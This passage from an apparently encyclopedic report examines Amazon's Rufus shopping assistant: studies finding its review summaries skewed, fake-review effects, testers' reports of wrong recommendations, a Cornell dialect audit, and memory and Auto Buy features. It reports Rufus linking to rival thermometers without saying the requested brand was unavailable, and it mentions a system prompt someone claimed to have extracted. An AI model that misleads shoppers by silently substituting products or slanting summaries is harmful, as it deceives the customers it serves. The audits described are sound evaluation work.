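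The percentages make the complaints look rarer than they were, because since 2019 customers have been able to leave a star rating without writing a review. If only 100 of the board game's 500 ratings came with text, the four critical reviews would be 4% of the written ones, which is still too few to justify giving complaints a third of the paragraph.

Sellers worried that the summaries would reduce their holiday sales. A consultant told Bloomberg about a product with 1,400 four- and five-star ratings whose summary said some customers thought its quality was poor, a view held by fewer than 2%. Sellers benefit when complaints disappear, so their objections need checking, but Bloomberg's counts support them.

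Amazon replied that the highlights were helping customers find what they wanted and increasing sellers' sales. It said it had heard very few concerns, would keep improving the feature, and would take questions through Seller Support. Higher sales would not prove that the summaries were accurate, because a summary can raise sales by leaving out complaints. The consultant said emailing Seller Support was often futile and wanted a proper way to dispute a misleading summary.

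### Studies that found summaries too positive

Bloomberg tested an early version on a small number of products. Later studies of other systems found a bias toward praise. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared AI summaries on TripAdvisor with 96,630 reviews of 905 hotels. On a scale from -1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.94 for the summaries and 0.71 for the reviews. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Part of the gap may come from the scoring tool, which relies heavily on positive and negative words. A paragraph that lists mostly good points can score near the maximum even if it includes a complaint.

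The two findings are compatible. The products in Bloomberg's table all had at least 4.5 stars, and almost any criticism in a three-sentence summary of such a product will make up a larger share of the summary than of the reviews. Reviews of a poorly rated hotel contain many more complaints that a summary can soften or omit.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four language models changed the sentiment of 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews when summarizing them one at a time. Another model labeled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three models and 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. The most common change was from positive to neutral. The models were small or old by 2025 standards, and summarizing one review is a different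 task from combining hundreds.

The same group at UC San Diego also had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. ScienceBlog reports that those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for the originals. However, the researchers had looked for extreme cases, such as negative reviews that a model had turned positive, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. The 32-point gap therefore measures how much a badly distorted summary can mislead people, and is weak evidence about the effect of a typical one.

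### Fake reviews as input

Fortune (2023) cited reports that between 15% and 40% of reviews on Amazon were fake. Amazon said that the highlights used only trusted reviews from verified purchases, and that its software and investigators worked to block fakes. But verification proves only that someone bought the product, and sellers who want fake praise often have reviewers buy the item and then refund them.

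Reading a review is not a reliable way to tell whether it is fake either. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could distinguish real reviews from ones written by a language model. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better and tended to accept fake reviews as real.

Zhai and Ching argue that Amazon's method of summarizing reviews gives fake ones extra weight. Paid reviewers tend to praise the same general qualities at length, while real customers describe more varied experiences, so software that looks for common topics will draw more heavily on the fakes. In an archive of older Amazon reviews, the researchers found that 50% of likely fakes fell into common topics, compared with 44% of other five-star reviews.

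They then collected data on 16,921 products from Amazon's store in September 2025. A commercial website that grades the credibility of reviews supplied a list of suspicious products. Among products from outside sellers, summaries of the suspicious ones were about a tenth of a star more positive than summaries of others with similar ratings in the same search results. The difference is small for one shopper, but it favored sellers who were more likely to have cheated.

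No one could be certain which products had fake reviews, so the researchers also compared summaries for items sold by Amazon itself, which rarely has reason to buy reviews, with those for items from outside sellers. Summaries for the outside sellers' items were again more positive, but the difference disappeared for products above $100. This fits the fake-review explanation, because sellers refund reviewers the purchase price, which makes fake reviews of expensive items costly.

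The evidence on sales is weaker. After August 2023, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by about 20% relative to other products. But Amazon first showed the highlights only to some US shoppers on mobile devices, and other changes to the store could have affected the same sellers.

### What readers did with the summaries

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Amazon's summaries influence people. The researchers asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, then again after reading an AI summary and after reading four customer reviews. Half read the summary before the reviews, and half read it after them. The researchers had edited real summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each.

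In the study, a summary moved people's opinion by an estimated 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only 0.4 when it came after. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, so an inflated complaint like the one about the board game could hurt a seller more than inflated praise would help. Amazon's real summaries are usually milder than the edited ones, and their effect is probably smaller.

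When participants read a summary and then reviews that contradicted it, their opinions shifted toward the reviews. Most ranked the reviews as more helpful, but in over a quarter of cases the summary had influenced them more than the reviews they ranked above it. Amazon's product pages put the summary before the reviews, so shoppers who stopped at the summary didn't see the reviews that might have corrected it.

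## Product recommendations and what testers found

Testers criticized Rufus most for its answers to shoppers who wanted help choosing a product, such as the best winter gloves, and less for its answers about a product the shopper already had in mind, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. In its first months, Rufus mostly answered requests for recommendations by suggesting kinds of product to look at and searches to run. By November 2024 it was naming five particular products, some of them plainly wrong.

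### From categories to five products

At launch, Rufus answered questions about activities such as cold-weather golf with what Amazon called "shoppable product categories", including jackets and gloves. The beta's links for particular items also led mostly to search results. GeekWire suspected that Amazon designed them this way to keep sponsored listings in view.

Axios' *Prompt* (2024) reported in March that the beta sometimes showed specific products. But after the general release in July, Marketplace Pulse, a research firm that follows online marketplaces, found that Rufus did not recommend any. When asked "What are the best cycling gloves for winter?", it offered a few links to searches the shopper could have typed. It also did not name the cheapest batteries for a TV remote. The firm thought Rufus gave good answers about a product already on the screen, though the chatbot occasionally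 invented facts and could not answer questions about price.

Amazon described the same period more favorably. It wrote that when a customer asked for a pool umbrella for Florida, Rufus gave facts about the state's weather and humidity and suggested features to look for. This advice is useful, but it doesn't recommend a specific umbrella.

In the fall, Rufus began answering such questions with five products, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon’s Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong*, published in November 2024. A shopper could buy one in two clicks, on the product and then on the buy button.

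Naming products made Rufus's errors easier to see. A suggestion to look at "gaming TVs" can hardly be wrong, and most shoppers will scroll past a wall mount if it is one of 50 search results. They are more likely to notice it as one of five recommendations. A claim that a product is the cheapest is also easy to check, because anyone can look for a lower price.

Bad recommendations also harm shoppers more when they come from a chatbot than from search results. Shoppers who compare pictures, prices and ratings in search results catch many bad matches. People often ask a chatbot to avoid that work, so they are less likely to notice that a recommended glove has no fingertips before it arrives.

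Rufus's recommendations also raised the stakes for sellers. Marketplace Pulse counted more than 40,000 cycling gloves in Amazon's catalog, but a Rufus answer had room for only five, so a seller left out had little chance of a sale from that conversation. One seller quoted by ConsumerAffairs made the unverified complaint that Rufus gave shoppers false, disparaging information about a product while praising its competitors.

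### Tests of the beta, February and March 2024

GeekWire's reporter, who had asked Rufus about a bike trainer in February, was the most positive of the early testers. Rufus also gave relevant details and links in a long chat about stick vacuum cleaners, and a useful answer about whether a cat food would suit kittens. Despite the later confusion over the bike's specifications, the reporter was impressed by Rufus's potential to make people savvier shoppers.

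An Axios reporter asked Rufus for gift ideas for several people, including an 11-year-old son and a Lego-obsessed journalist who also liked sports. The reporter found the suggestions "rather generic", but added that it is hard to impress someone who already knows the recipient well. Rufus also answered similar questions very differently. Asked what to consider when buying a washing machine, it covered capacity, noise and energy efficiency. Asked the same about an ice maker, it only suggested ice makers to buy.

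At that time the store sent each question typed into the search bar to either Rufus or ordinary search, and the two were easy to confuse. When Axios asked for gifts for people with extremist views, some of the replies were lists of T-shirts from ordinary search. Axios later updated its story to clarify that not all the replies had come from the chatbot.

Shira Ovide of *The Washington Post* gave the harshest verdict. She tested Rufus for several days in March and called it "mostly useless", though not a disaster. *We tested Amazons new AI shopping chatbot. Its not good* (Tarwater, 2024) reposted her column in full. Ovide disclosed that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the *Post*.

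Ovide asked what a beginner needed to compost at home. Rufus gave only basic advice for some phrasings of the question. For another, it listed a small bin, liners, a garden fork and a compost thermometer. The list mixed up two projects, since the bin and liners are for collecting scraps in a kitchen, while the fork and thermometer are for a heap in the yard. The link for the bin led to a huge number of countertop products.

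Ovide also asked Rufus several times for cycling gloves that would keep hands warm in winter. One recommended pair had short fingers and was meant for warm weather. The manufacturer of another pair described it as suitable for cool weather or as a layer under warmer gloves. Ovide usually couldn't tell why Rufus had chosen a product. Rufus did better on narrow questions, such as whether a watch was waterproof or how long a keyboard's battery lasted.

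Amazon told the *Post* that feedback from people testing Rufus "has been positive". It added that the chatbot was still in development and might give unhelpful suggestions. The company said it would investigate and fix the problems. Best of AI's *Amazon's new Rufus chatbot isn't bad -- but it isn't great, either* (2024) summarizes a TechCrunch review from the same month, which also found the answers inconsistent and sometimes irrelevant.

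These reviewers each asked Rufus a few dozen questions at most, chosen partly to find weaknesses, so their results cannot show how often it failed. The reviewers agreed that Rufus was better at describing a product than at choosing one, and Marketplace Pulse found the same that summer.

### Wrong products, November and December 2024

Marketplace Pulse's November post lists four failures. When asked for gaming TVs, Rufus included products that were not TVs. When asked for the cheapest options, it returned items that were not the cheapest. It suggested marathon shoes that "no runner or coach would recommend", according to the firm's founder, Juozas Kaziukėnas, and winter gloves that seemed to be picked from the catalog at random. Kaziukėnas concluded that Rufus had become more confident but no more intelligent.

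The post omits the names of the shoes and the number of attempts. The complaint about TVs needs no expert support, because anyone can tell whether a product is a television, but the complaint about shoes depends on Kaziukėnas's judgment of what runners and coaches would say.

Amazon has not explained these mistakes, but the way Rufus worked suggests how they could happen. The answering model chose from products that a search had already fetched. A search for gaming TVs could easily return accessories whose listings mention both words. If the search did not fetch the cheapest item, the model could not recommend it.

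Rufus could also substitute another product without telling the shopper. Schaaf, who writes about affiliate marketing, asked it about Thermapen, a brand of kitchen thermometer that Amazon does not sell, in *ChatGPT Tell Me What to Buy vs. Buy This for Me*. Rufus's description seemed accurate, but its links led to comparable thermometers from other brands, and it did not mention that Thermapens were unavailable on Amazon. Schaaf found this more disturbing in a conversation than on a page of search results, "almost like it's a person deceiving you".

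Around Black Friday, drone specialist Adam Juniper, managing editor of Digital Camera World, found errors in Rufus's answers that most shoppers would have missed. His article *Should I trust the MORONIC Amazon AI 'Beta' Rufus* describes asking for cheap drone deals and getting a picture of one drone with the name of another. When he asked about safety, Rufus suggested a battery pack, which is not a safety feature, and a propeller guard that fits only one type of drone. Juniper was compiling the site's own list of drone deals at the time and joked about having an interest in the result.

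*E-commerce sites want AI bots to make holiday shopping easier* (Hadero, 2024) reported a test by the Associated Press. The reporter asked for gifts for a brother and got a T-shirt, a keychain and a knife engraved "BEST BROTHER EVER". After five minutes of chat, Rufus suggested Barcelona soccer jerseys, but it could not say which seller had the lowest price. In another search, it gave a skin serum's pre-discount price instead of the current one, though the store's databases presumably held both.

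In two general replies that winter, Amazon did not dispute the testers' examples. A spokesperson told ConsumerAffairs that the company cared "a lot about accuracy" and would keep training its models. Rajiv Mehta, the vice president in charge, told the Associated Press that Rufus was "constantly learning" and could now ask shoppers follow-up questions to improve its suggestions.

### Forty shoppers and their simulated twins, 2025

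*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* describes a study of ordinary shoppers using Rufus. The researchers recruited 50 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Forty people completed the study, each doing two shopping tasks with Rufus, and the researchers analyzed the resulting 80 sessions.

One group looked for a computer monitor and an outfit for a summer wedding. The other looked for a desk chair and a hiking jacket. The instructions set firm conditions:

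- a monitor for up to $400 with the highest possible resolution
- an $800 chair that was ergonomic for long working hours
- an outfit for up to $200 that suited a green-themed wedding
- a waterproof hiking jacket for up to $200

Participants put their choice in the cart but did not have to pay for it. A browser extension recorded their clicks and messages, and sometimes prompted them to explain what they had just done. Afterward they rated Rufus on matters such as accuracy, trust and effort.

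All the participants found a product, after about six minutes of shopping and only two messages to Rufus. On average, they rated their satisfaction with their choice at 4.5 out of 5. Several praised Rufus's speed, and one compared it to "a personal shopper". Others disliked seeing fewer products at once than a search would have shown. Two complained about how Rufus handled gender. It showed one of them men's clothing and treated the other, who wanted a wedding outfit, as a woman.

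This result is much better than those of the press tests. The newer version of Rufus may partly explain it, but the tasks were also easier. The participants had a budget and clear requirements, whereas Rufus had to infer what was needed from Ovide's composting question. Participants also judged their choices within minutes, without having worn the jacket or sat in the chair. People can usually find a monitor for $400 with or without a chatbot, and nobody did the same tasks with ordinary search, so the study cannot show whether Rufus helped.

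The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI agents could replace such participants in future studies. For each person, they created a "digital twin" by instructing a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to act like that person. They gave it the participant's age, income, personality, shopping habits and descriptions of daily life. The twin then operated Amazon's website, chatted with Rufus, chose products and filled in the same survey.

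| Measure | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus per session | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions tapped | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Choices that duplicated another in the same group | 23% | 45% |
| Satisfaction with the chosen product (out of 5) | 4.5 | 3.97 |

The twins' shopping trips broadly resembled those of the people they imitated, but a person and their twin chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. One participant chose a 27-inch LG monitor, for example, while the twin chose an MSI model. Both had 4K resolution, so the choices reflected a difference of taste rather than a mistake.

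The researchers also report that the twins closely matched people's decisions about whether to buy, scoring 0.9 out of 1. But all the people chose something, so a program that always put a product in the cart would have scored 1.

In the paper's detailed results, people were more likely than their simulated twins to prefer Rufus to ordinary search, but the introduction and a section heading report the opposite. The two groups' written comments differed more clearly. The twins praised Rufus for being organized and efficient and rarely mentioned a frustration, while people noticed that it recommended clothes for the wrong gender. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated shoppers could miss faults that annoy real ones.

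### Later tests

By September 2025, Rufus readily recommended products, sometimes when it should have explained or compared them. In Hypotenuse AI's *Amazon Rufus Review*, testers asked for a carry-on backpack that fits under an airplane seat, and Rufus listed several without giving reasons for choosing them. When they asked it to compare a pair of Bose headphones with a pair from Sony, it listed the features of each without comparing them. They then asked which was better overall, and it recommended two entirely different pairs. Hypotenuse AI sells software for writing product listings and used the review to urge brands to improve theirs, but Rufus clearly failed to follow the conversation about headphones.

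Rufus did better in a Bloomberg test two months later. In *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*, Soper and Day (2025) asked several chatbots what to buy a mother. Walmart's Sparky and OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested bathrobes, and Perplexity suggested a wooden photo frame. Only Rufus asked questions first, about the mother's hobbies and the price range. When told she liked classic films, it suggested a DVD set of movies starring Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn.

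This closely resembles the Associated Press test, in which Rufus suggested an engraved knife before learning anything about the brother. But it is only one conversation, and gift ideas can't be checked against a correct answer. Nobody appears to have asked the 2025 version the earlier questions about gaming TVs or the cheapest items.

When Amazon retired the Rufus name in May 2026, Intelligencer's *Why Amazon Put Down Rufus, Its Loyal AI Assistant* said the chatbot showed Amazon's products with fewer ads and less clutter than the search page, but was mostly a more awkward way to reach them.

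### Errors of fact and matters of taste

Some of the testers' complaints were about factual errors, such as recommending gloves without fingertips for winter. Others were about taste, such as a knife engraved "BEST BROTHER EVER", which some brothers would like. Amazon could correct the factual errors with better product data and searches, but Rufus needed more information about the recipient to suggest better gifts.

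In late 2025 Amazon announced more than 50 upgrades and new features for Rufus. It now suggested either categories or specific items, depending on how specific the request was. Several of the new features relate to the earlier complaints.

| Complaint | Tester | Type | Relevant later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming "TVs" that were not TVs | Marketplace Pulse | Fact | General improvements to product search |
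| "Cheapest" items that were not | Marketplace Pulse | Fact | Searches with a price limit, such as jeans under $40 |
| Outdated price for a serum | Hadero | Fact | Price history for each product |
| Warm-weather gloves for winter | Ovide | Fact | General improvements to product search |
| Unsuitable marathon shoes | Marketplace Pulse | Mostly taste | Advice from newspapers and magazines |
| Generic gifts | Axios, Hadero | Taste | Follow-up questions and stored preferences |

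The evidence of improvement is strongest for recommendations that depend on taste. Rufus could ask about a gift recipient or use stored details about the customer's family, and the Bloomberg test suggests that the questions helped. The changes meant to reduce factual errors are less convincing. A price limit excludes jeans that cost $60 but does not find the cheapest pair, and a price history is useful only if Rufus also gives the right current price. Amazon wrote that product search had improved but gave no error rate.

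An internal Amazon document suggests that such errors were common. Amazon's staff wrote that many of Rufus's answers were factually wrong or incomplete and that customers lacked the expertise to notice, according to a passage quoted in Le Recul's *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026), a French review of the assistant that succeeded Rufus. The review says Reuters published the document on 13 November 2026. The quoted passage gives no error rate or date, so it may describe an early version of Rufus. The staff's account fits the drone test, in which Juniper recognized the incompatible propeller guard only because of years spent writing about drones.

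## A 2025 test of Rufus in different English dialects

In mid-2025, three Cornell University researchers published a test in which they asked Rufus the same shopping questions in six varieties of English (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, 2025). Journalists and researchers had previously tested the quality of Rufus's recommendations, but not whether it worked equally well for people who write in different dialects. Rufus gave more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English. It did especially badly when a question about a product left out the word "is".

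A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Standard American English is the variety that Americans use in schools and offices. Features of people's dialects often appear in what they type, so a chatbot may treat them differently even if they never mention who they are or where they come from.

### Quality-of-service harm

The researchers looked for quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system works less well for some people than for others. For example, two shoppers might ask whether a jacket is machine washable, and one gets the care instructions while the other gets links to different jackets. The second shopper has received worse service, even though the reply isn't insulting.

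Earlier research on dialects had mostly looked for insulting or stereotyped replies. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) describes a study that compared ChatGPT's replies to several dialects, including Indian, Irish and Nigerian English, with its replies to American and British English. Stereotyping was 18% worse in the replies to the dialects, and demeaning content was 25% worse. A shopping chatbot could avoid both problems and still fail to answer a dialect speaker's question.

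### The problem with paired tweets

Researchers who study dialect bias often use pairs of texts that should differ only in dialect. One well-known collection contains about 2,000 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by a paid online worker. Hofmann and colleagues had used it to test what language models predicted about a tweet's author, such as the person's likely job.

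Harvey and colleagues decided against these tweets because the rewriting had changed more than the dialect. Workers followed instructions to spell out abbreviations such as "lol", correct the punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the standard versions more formal. They also removed swear words they had been instructed to keep. In over 10% of pairs, the original tweet contained more common swear words than the rewritten one. A model that judged the original author harshly might have been reacting to the swearing.

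This is a good reason to distrust the collection, but the bias may still be real. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a newer and larger set of paired tweets, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. All six models in that study tended to continue African American English text in standard English.

The tweets had another drawback for testing Rufus, which is that nobody wrote them to a shopping assistant.

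### From 30 questions to 720 prompts

The Cornell researchers collected 30 questions from two Amazon posts, the launch announcement and a later article about what customers were asking. The questions included "What do I need for cold weather golf?", "Compare OLED and QLED TVs" and "Where is my order?" Six each asked about a specific product: a pickleball paddle, a jacket, a cordless drill, a coffee maker, a mascara and a backpack. For each of these, the researchers searched Amazon for that kind of product and picked one at random from the first page of results.

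Amazon had published these questions to show what Rufus could do, so they were probably easier for it than many of shoppers' own questions.

The researchers then converted each question into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that changes a sentence's grammar according to fixed rules. The rules come from linguists' research, and native speakers checked them, according to *Multi-VALUE* (2022), the paper that introduced the program. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She is always studying". One rule turns it into "She always studying", and the full set of rules for African American English can turn it into "She always be studying".

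Harvey and colleagues warn that language models, which could also have rewritten the questions, exaggerate dialects. Multi-VALUE applies each dialect feature about as often as linguists have found it in real speech. For example, it always applies an obligatory feature but applies a rare one only 30% of the time.

The researchers wrote each question in four ways, from most to least formal:

1. With normal capital letters and punctuation.
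2. In lowercase.
3. In lowercase without punctuation.
4. In lowercase without punctuation and with typos, such as a doubled letter, a missing letter or a letter from the next key on the keyboard.

Thirty questions in six varieties and four styles made 720 prompts. Each variety had 120, of which 30 contained typos.

The program worked better for some dialects than others. It left many Chicano English questions unchanged, and the researchers kept those as valid Chicano English. It changed some Appalachian English questions so much that the researchers thought the meaning was lost, so they discarded those and generated new ones.

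### Asking the questions and marking the answers

The researchers typed the prompts into the Amazon app by hand. They used a new account and cleared the chat history after every question, so earlier purchases and conversations could not affect the answers. They asked each question once because Rufus consistently gave the same reply when they repeated a prompt.

The researchers marked a reply "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it could not get some piece of information, and "incorrect" if the reply contained a factual error. For example, when a typo had turned "OLED" into "olde", Rufus explained that "Olde TVs" were known for their vintage look. An answer about a particular product counted as correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page, and an answer about an order counted as correct if it linked to the customer's list of orders.

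These rules were simple to apply, but they could miss bad recommendations, because Rufus could suggest poor dinosaur toys without saying anything false about them. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) used a method better suited to this problem, although it did not test Rufus. Language models picked 20 items from a list in response to a request in Southern American English, Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English, so researchers can compare the choices directly.

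Harvey and colleagues do not report having a second person mark the replies or hiding the dialect from whoever marked them. This matters more for borderline cases than for obvious failures, such as a reply that lists other jackets.

### Results by dialect

The paper shows each dialect's error rates in a bar chart without giving the figures, but it reports which differences from standard American English were statistically significant. In the table, a dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

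| Variety | Unsure replies | Incorrect replies | Incorrect replies when both versions had typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | – | – | – |
| Chicano English | – | – | – |
| African American English | – | More (p < 0.01) | – |
| Indian English | More (p < 0.01) | More (p < 0.01) | – |
| Singaporean English | More (p < 0.01) | More (p < 0.01) | More (p < 0.05) |

These results come from paired t-tests, which compared replies to each question in a dialect with replies to the same question in standard English. A p-value below 0.01 means a difference this large would appear less than 1% of the time if dialect had no effect. The researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons, since some would look significant by chance. An analysis of variance (ANOVA) also found significant differences across all six varieties and across the combinations of dialect and writing style.

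The researchers conclude that typos made the gap between dialects worse. Their chart supports this, since error rates were highest for dialect questions with typos. But when they compared each dialect with standard English that also had typos, only the Singaporean result was statistically significant. The test used just 30 prompts with typos per dialect, so it could easily have missed real differences in the others. Singaporean English was the only one of the five dialects for which native speakers had not checked Multi-VALUE's output.

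The lack of a significant difference for Chicano English is not very reassuring either, because many of the questions in that dialect were identical to the originals.

The test used questions written by a program, and no people writing in African American English took part. The increase in unsure replies was significant only for Indian and Singaporean English. Burke, however, wrote that Rufus gave vague or incorrect answers to people writing in African American English. Harvey and colleagues caution that questions written by a program can show bias against text in a dialect, but not against Black Americans or Singaporeans as people.

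### Questions without "is"

The paper includes screenshots of two replies from the product page of the same jacket.

| Variety | Question | What Rufus did |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | "is this jacket machine washable?" | Gave the type of fabric and the care instructions |
| African American English | "this here jacket machine washable?" | Showed links to different jackets |

The second question omits "is". This feature, called the zero copula, is common in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a particular product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases, or 6%. When the verb was missing, it failed in 25 of 36 cases, or 69%, each time by searching for other products.

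Each question appeared in four writing styles, so the 36 cases probably represent only nine different sentences, which makes them weaker evidence than 36 unrelated cases. The gap is still too large to be likely due to chance, but the failure rate could be quite different for other products and questions.

Some of the sentences also differed in other ways, although the researchers call the two groups "otherwise identical". The question in the screenshot adds "here" as well as dropping "is". A cleaner test would remove only the verb from a standard question.

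Pan and colleagues, who include Koenecke, tested single rules in this way on three other language models, using multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science. Three features caused much of the loss in accuracy: the zero copula, "y'all", and "it" in place of "there", as in "it's a store on the corner". On the questions where it applied, each feature accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost when the researchers used all of a dialect's rules.

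However, the losses were much smaller than Rufus's. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, switching to African American English reduced accuracy by 1 to 16 percentage points, whereas Rufus's error rate rose by 64 points when "is" was missing. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but ordinary language models can evidently understand most such sentences.

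Rufus likely failed because its query planner, which runs before it writes an answer, selected a store search instead of a look at the product page. Without "is", the question about the jacket resembles the search terms "jacket machine washable", which people usually type when they want a list of jackets. This is a guess, because Amazon has not explained the failure. If it is right, people who type in clipped phrases would have had the same trouble whatever their dialect.

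It would also make the problem fairly easy to fix, because Amazon could add questions without "is" to the planner's training examples. Harvey and colleagues likewise expected that training Rufus to handle such common patterns could greatly improve its service.

Rufus was more often unsure and more often wrong in Indian English, and the researchers did not identify a feature that caused this. The missing verb (the zero copula) does not explain these results, because it is not common in that dialect.

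### The copy of Rufus

Typing 720 questions by hand was slow, so the researchers also made an imitation of Rufus that they could test automatically. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a set of instructions that someone online claimed to have extracted from Rufus, though the researchers could not confirm that the instructions were real. They then sent the imitation 1,620 prompts.

The copy had no access to Amazon's product information, so the researchers marked only whether its replies expressed uncertainty. They also did so more often when the question was in a dialect. On identical prompts, the copy's replies matched the real Rufus's more than 90% of the time in whether they expressed uncertainty.

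That figure may not mean much. If two chatbots each gave unsure answers 5% of the time, at random, they would still agree in about 90% of cases, because both would usually give a definite answer. The copy also could not search for the wrong jackets, so it offers no evidence about the most serious failure.

### How people really type

Questions written by people might have given Rufus more trouble. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. The average success rate of the models they tested fell from 60% on the standard versions to 53% on the rewritten ones. Performance dropped less when the researchers used rules to make similar changes. They concluded that the rules missed some of the ways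 speakers phrase a request.

Rules can also produce sentences that few speakers would write. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting language models to dialects, warns that Multi-VALUE may introduce stereotyped or overgeneralized patterns. "This here jacket" may be an example, at least in a message typed on a phone.

Many people also change how they write for a machine. Lin and colleagues note that dialect speakers may have to switch to standard English to get the full benefit of a technology, even if they prefer their own dialect. A shopper who did this would avoid the error with the jacket but do extra work that other shoppers don't. Nobody outside Amazon knows how often customers asked Rufus questions in a dialect, so the audit cannot show how many of them received worse answers.

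The test also left out most differences in vocabulary, which can matter a great deal in shopping. *DialectLLM* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a shopping assistant for red pants, meaning trousers if the customer is American but underwear if the customer is British. Multi-VALUE mainly changes grammar, so it would not change the word "pants".

Harvey and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call questions from real speakers the "gold standard" but used the program because recruiting people takes time and money. They also describe Rufus as a relatively low-stakes subject. A shopper who sees the wrong jackets can usually notice the mistake and ask again, which is annoying but rarely does lasting harm.

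### Later versions

Amazon does not appear to have responded publicly to the study. Burke's December 2025 article quotes Harvey calling this kind of bias "impactful and alarming" but includes no comment from the company.

By then Amazon had changed the system so that Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova models answered some questions alongside its own model. This may have helped. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, fell by about 6 percentage points on problems in African American English, compared with 12 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rate for OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, fell by 3 points. But a better model for answering questions would not help if the planner still sent it the wrong information.

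In November 2026, Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* reported that language models could still associate English dialects with stereotypes. That study was about how models judge writers rather than whether they answer their questions.

No one seems to have repeated the Cornell test on the later Rufus or on Alexa for Shopping. News 12 reported an outside test of the new assistant, but it covered products labeled "Made in USA", and Amazon disputed its conclusions. Harvey and colleagues published the code they used to alter their questions, so other researchers could repeat the full test. A shopper could check the main finding in a few minutes by asking the same question on a jacket's product page with and without the word "is".

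## Memory, price tracking and automatic purchases

By late 2025 Rufus had begun to fill carts and place orders, so a mistake could cost the shopper money. Before that, a bad answer had usually wasted only a little time.

In November 2025, shortly before the Black Friday sales, Amazon announced account memory, reordering by chat, price tracking and Auto Buy. Buy for Me, which buys items from other stores' websites, had started in April, at first in Amazon's ordinary search results rather than in Rufus. Shoppers still approved each purchase on a cart or checkout page with nearly all of these features, but with Auto Buy they approved a price in advance and Amazon placed the order later, possibly after months. Modern Retail's weekly column *Marketplace Briefing* pointed out in May 2026 that Amazon had added such features while Rufus was still officially a beta.

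### What Rufus remembered

Account memory drew on a customer's purchases and browsing in Amazon's store, and on facts the customer had mentioned in conversation. Amazon gave the example of a parent who had told Rufus about two sports-loving sons aged five and eight and a preference for organic produce. Rufus would suggest books about famous athletes and Xbox sports games if the parent asked for gift ideas, and organic tomatoes would come first if the parent searched for pasta ingredients.

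Memory also affected how Rufus described products. When the dog's owner asked about a Roomba robot vacuum, Rufus would emphasize that it cleans up pet hair. That is helpful if the vacuum is for the owner's home, but not if it is a gift for someone without a pet. Purchase histories have a similar weakness because they often include gifts and orders for others in the household.

Customers could ask Rufus what shopping information it remembered about them, then add or correct details in the chat. In the 2025 study of 40 shoppers, Rufus kept showing one participant men's clothing by mistake. A customer with that problem could now tell Rufus about the error, but would not think to ask what it remembered without first suspecting a mistake. In its announcement, Amazon did not mention any way to delete memories, turn the feature off, or approve details before Rufus stored them.

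Amazon planned to extend the memory to Kindle, Prime Video and Audible "in the coming months", which could let Rufus use a customer's choice of books, films and audiobooks. This might improve its gift ideas, but what people read can also reveal things they would not tell a shop, such as worries about an illness. In May 2026 Amazon began sharing the assistant's memory with its Echo devices, Digital Commerce 360 reported.

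### Reordering and photographed lists

Amazon's store already let customers repeat purchases through Buy Again, a tab that shows past purchases, and Subscribe and Save, which delivers regular items automatically at a discount. Customers pick exact products in both, but with Rufus they could describe the purchase instead, as in "Order the hiking boots and poles I browsed yesterday" or "Restock my pet supplies". If something was unavailable, Rufus could suggest an alternative.

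Descriptions are less precise, so Rufus had to work out what the customer meant. An order for flour and eggs does not show that they were for a pie, and someone who looked at six pairs of boots yesterday probably wants only one. Rufus then put its selection in the cart. The customer still had to review it and check out, although PPC Land, a marketing news site, called this "autonomous reorder functionality". Customers also made the final decision with scheduled actions, a later feature that could fill a cart every month.

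Customers with iPhones could also photograph a handwritten shopping list and have Rufus add the items to their cart. Amazon said the feature would come to Android phones soon. People often write "milk" or "batteries" on a list without a brand or size, so Rufus had to choose products as well as read the handwriting. Amazon published no error rate for either task. Mistakes would do little harm if the customer checked the cart, but it is easy to overlook a wrong item among 30 groceries.

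### Price history and alerts

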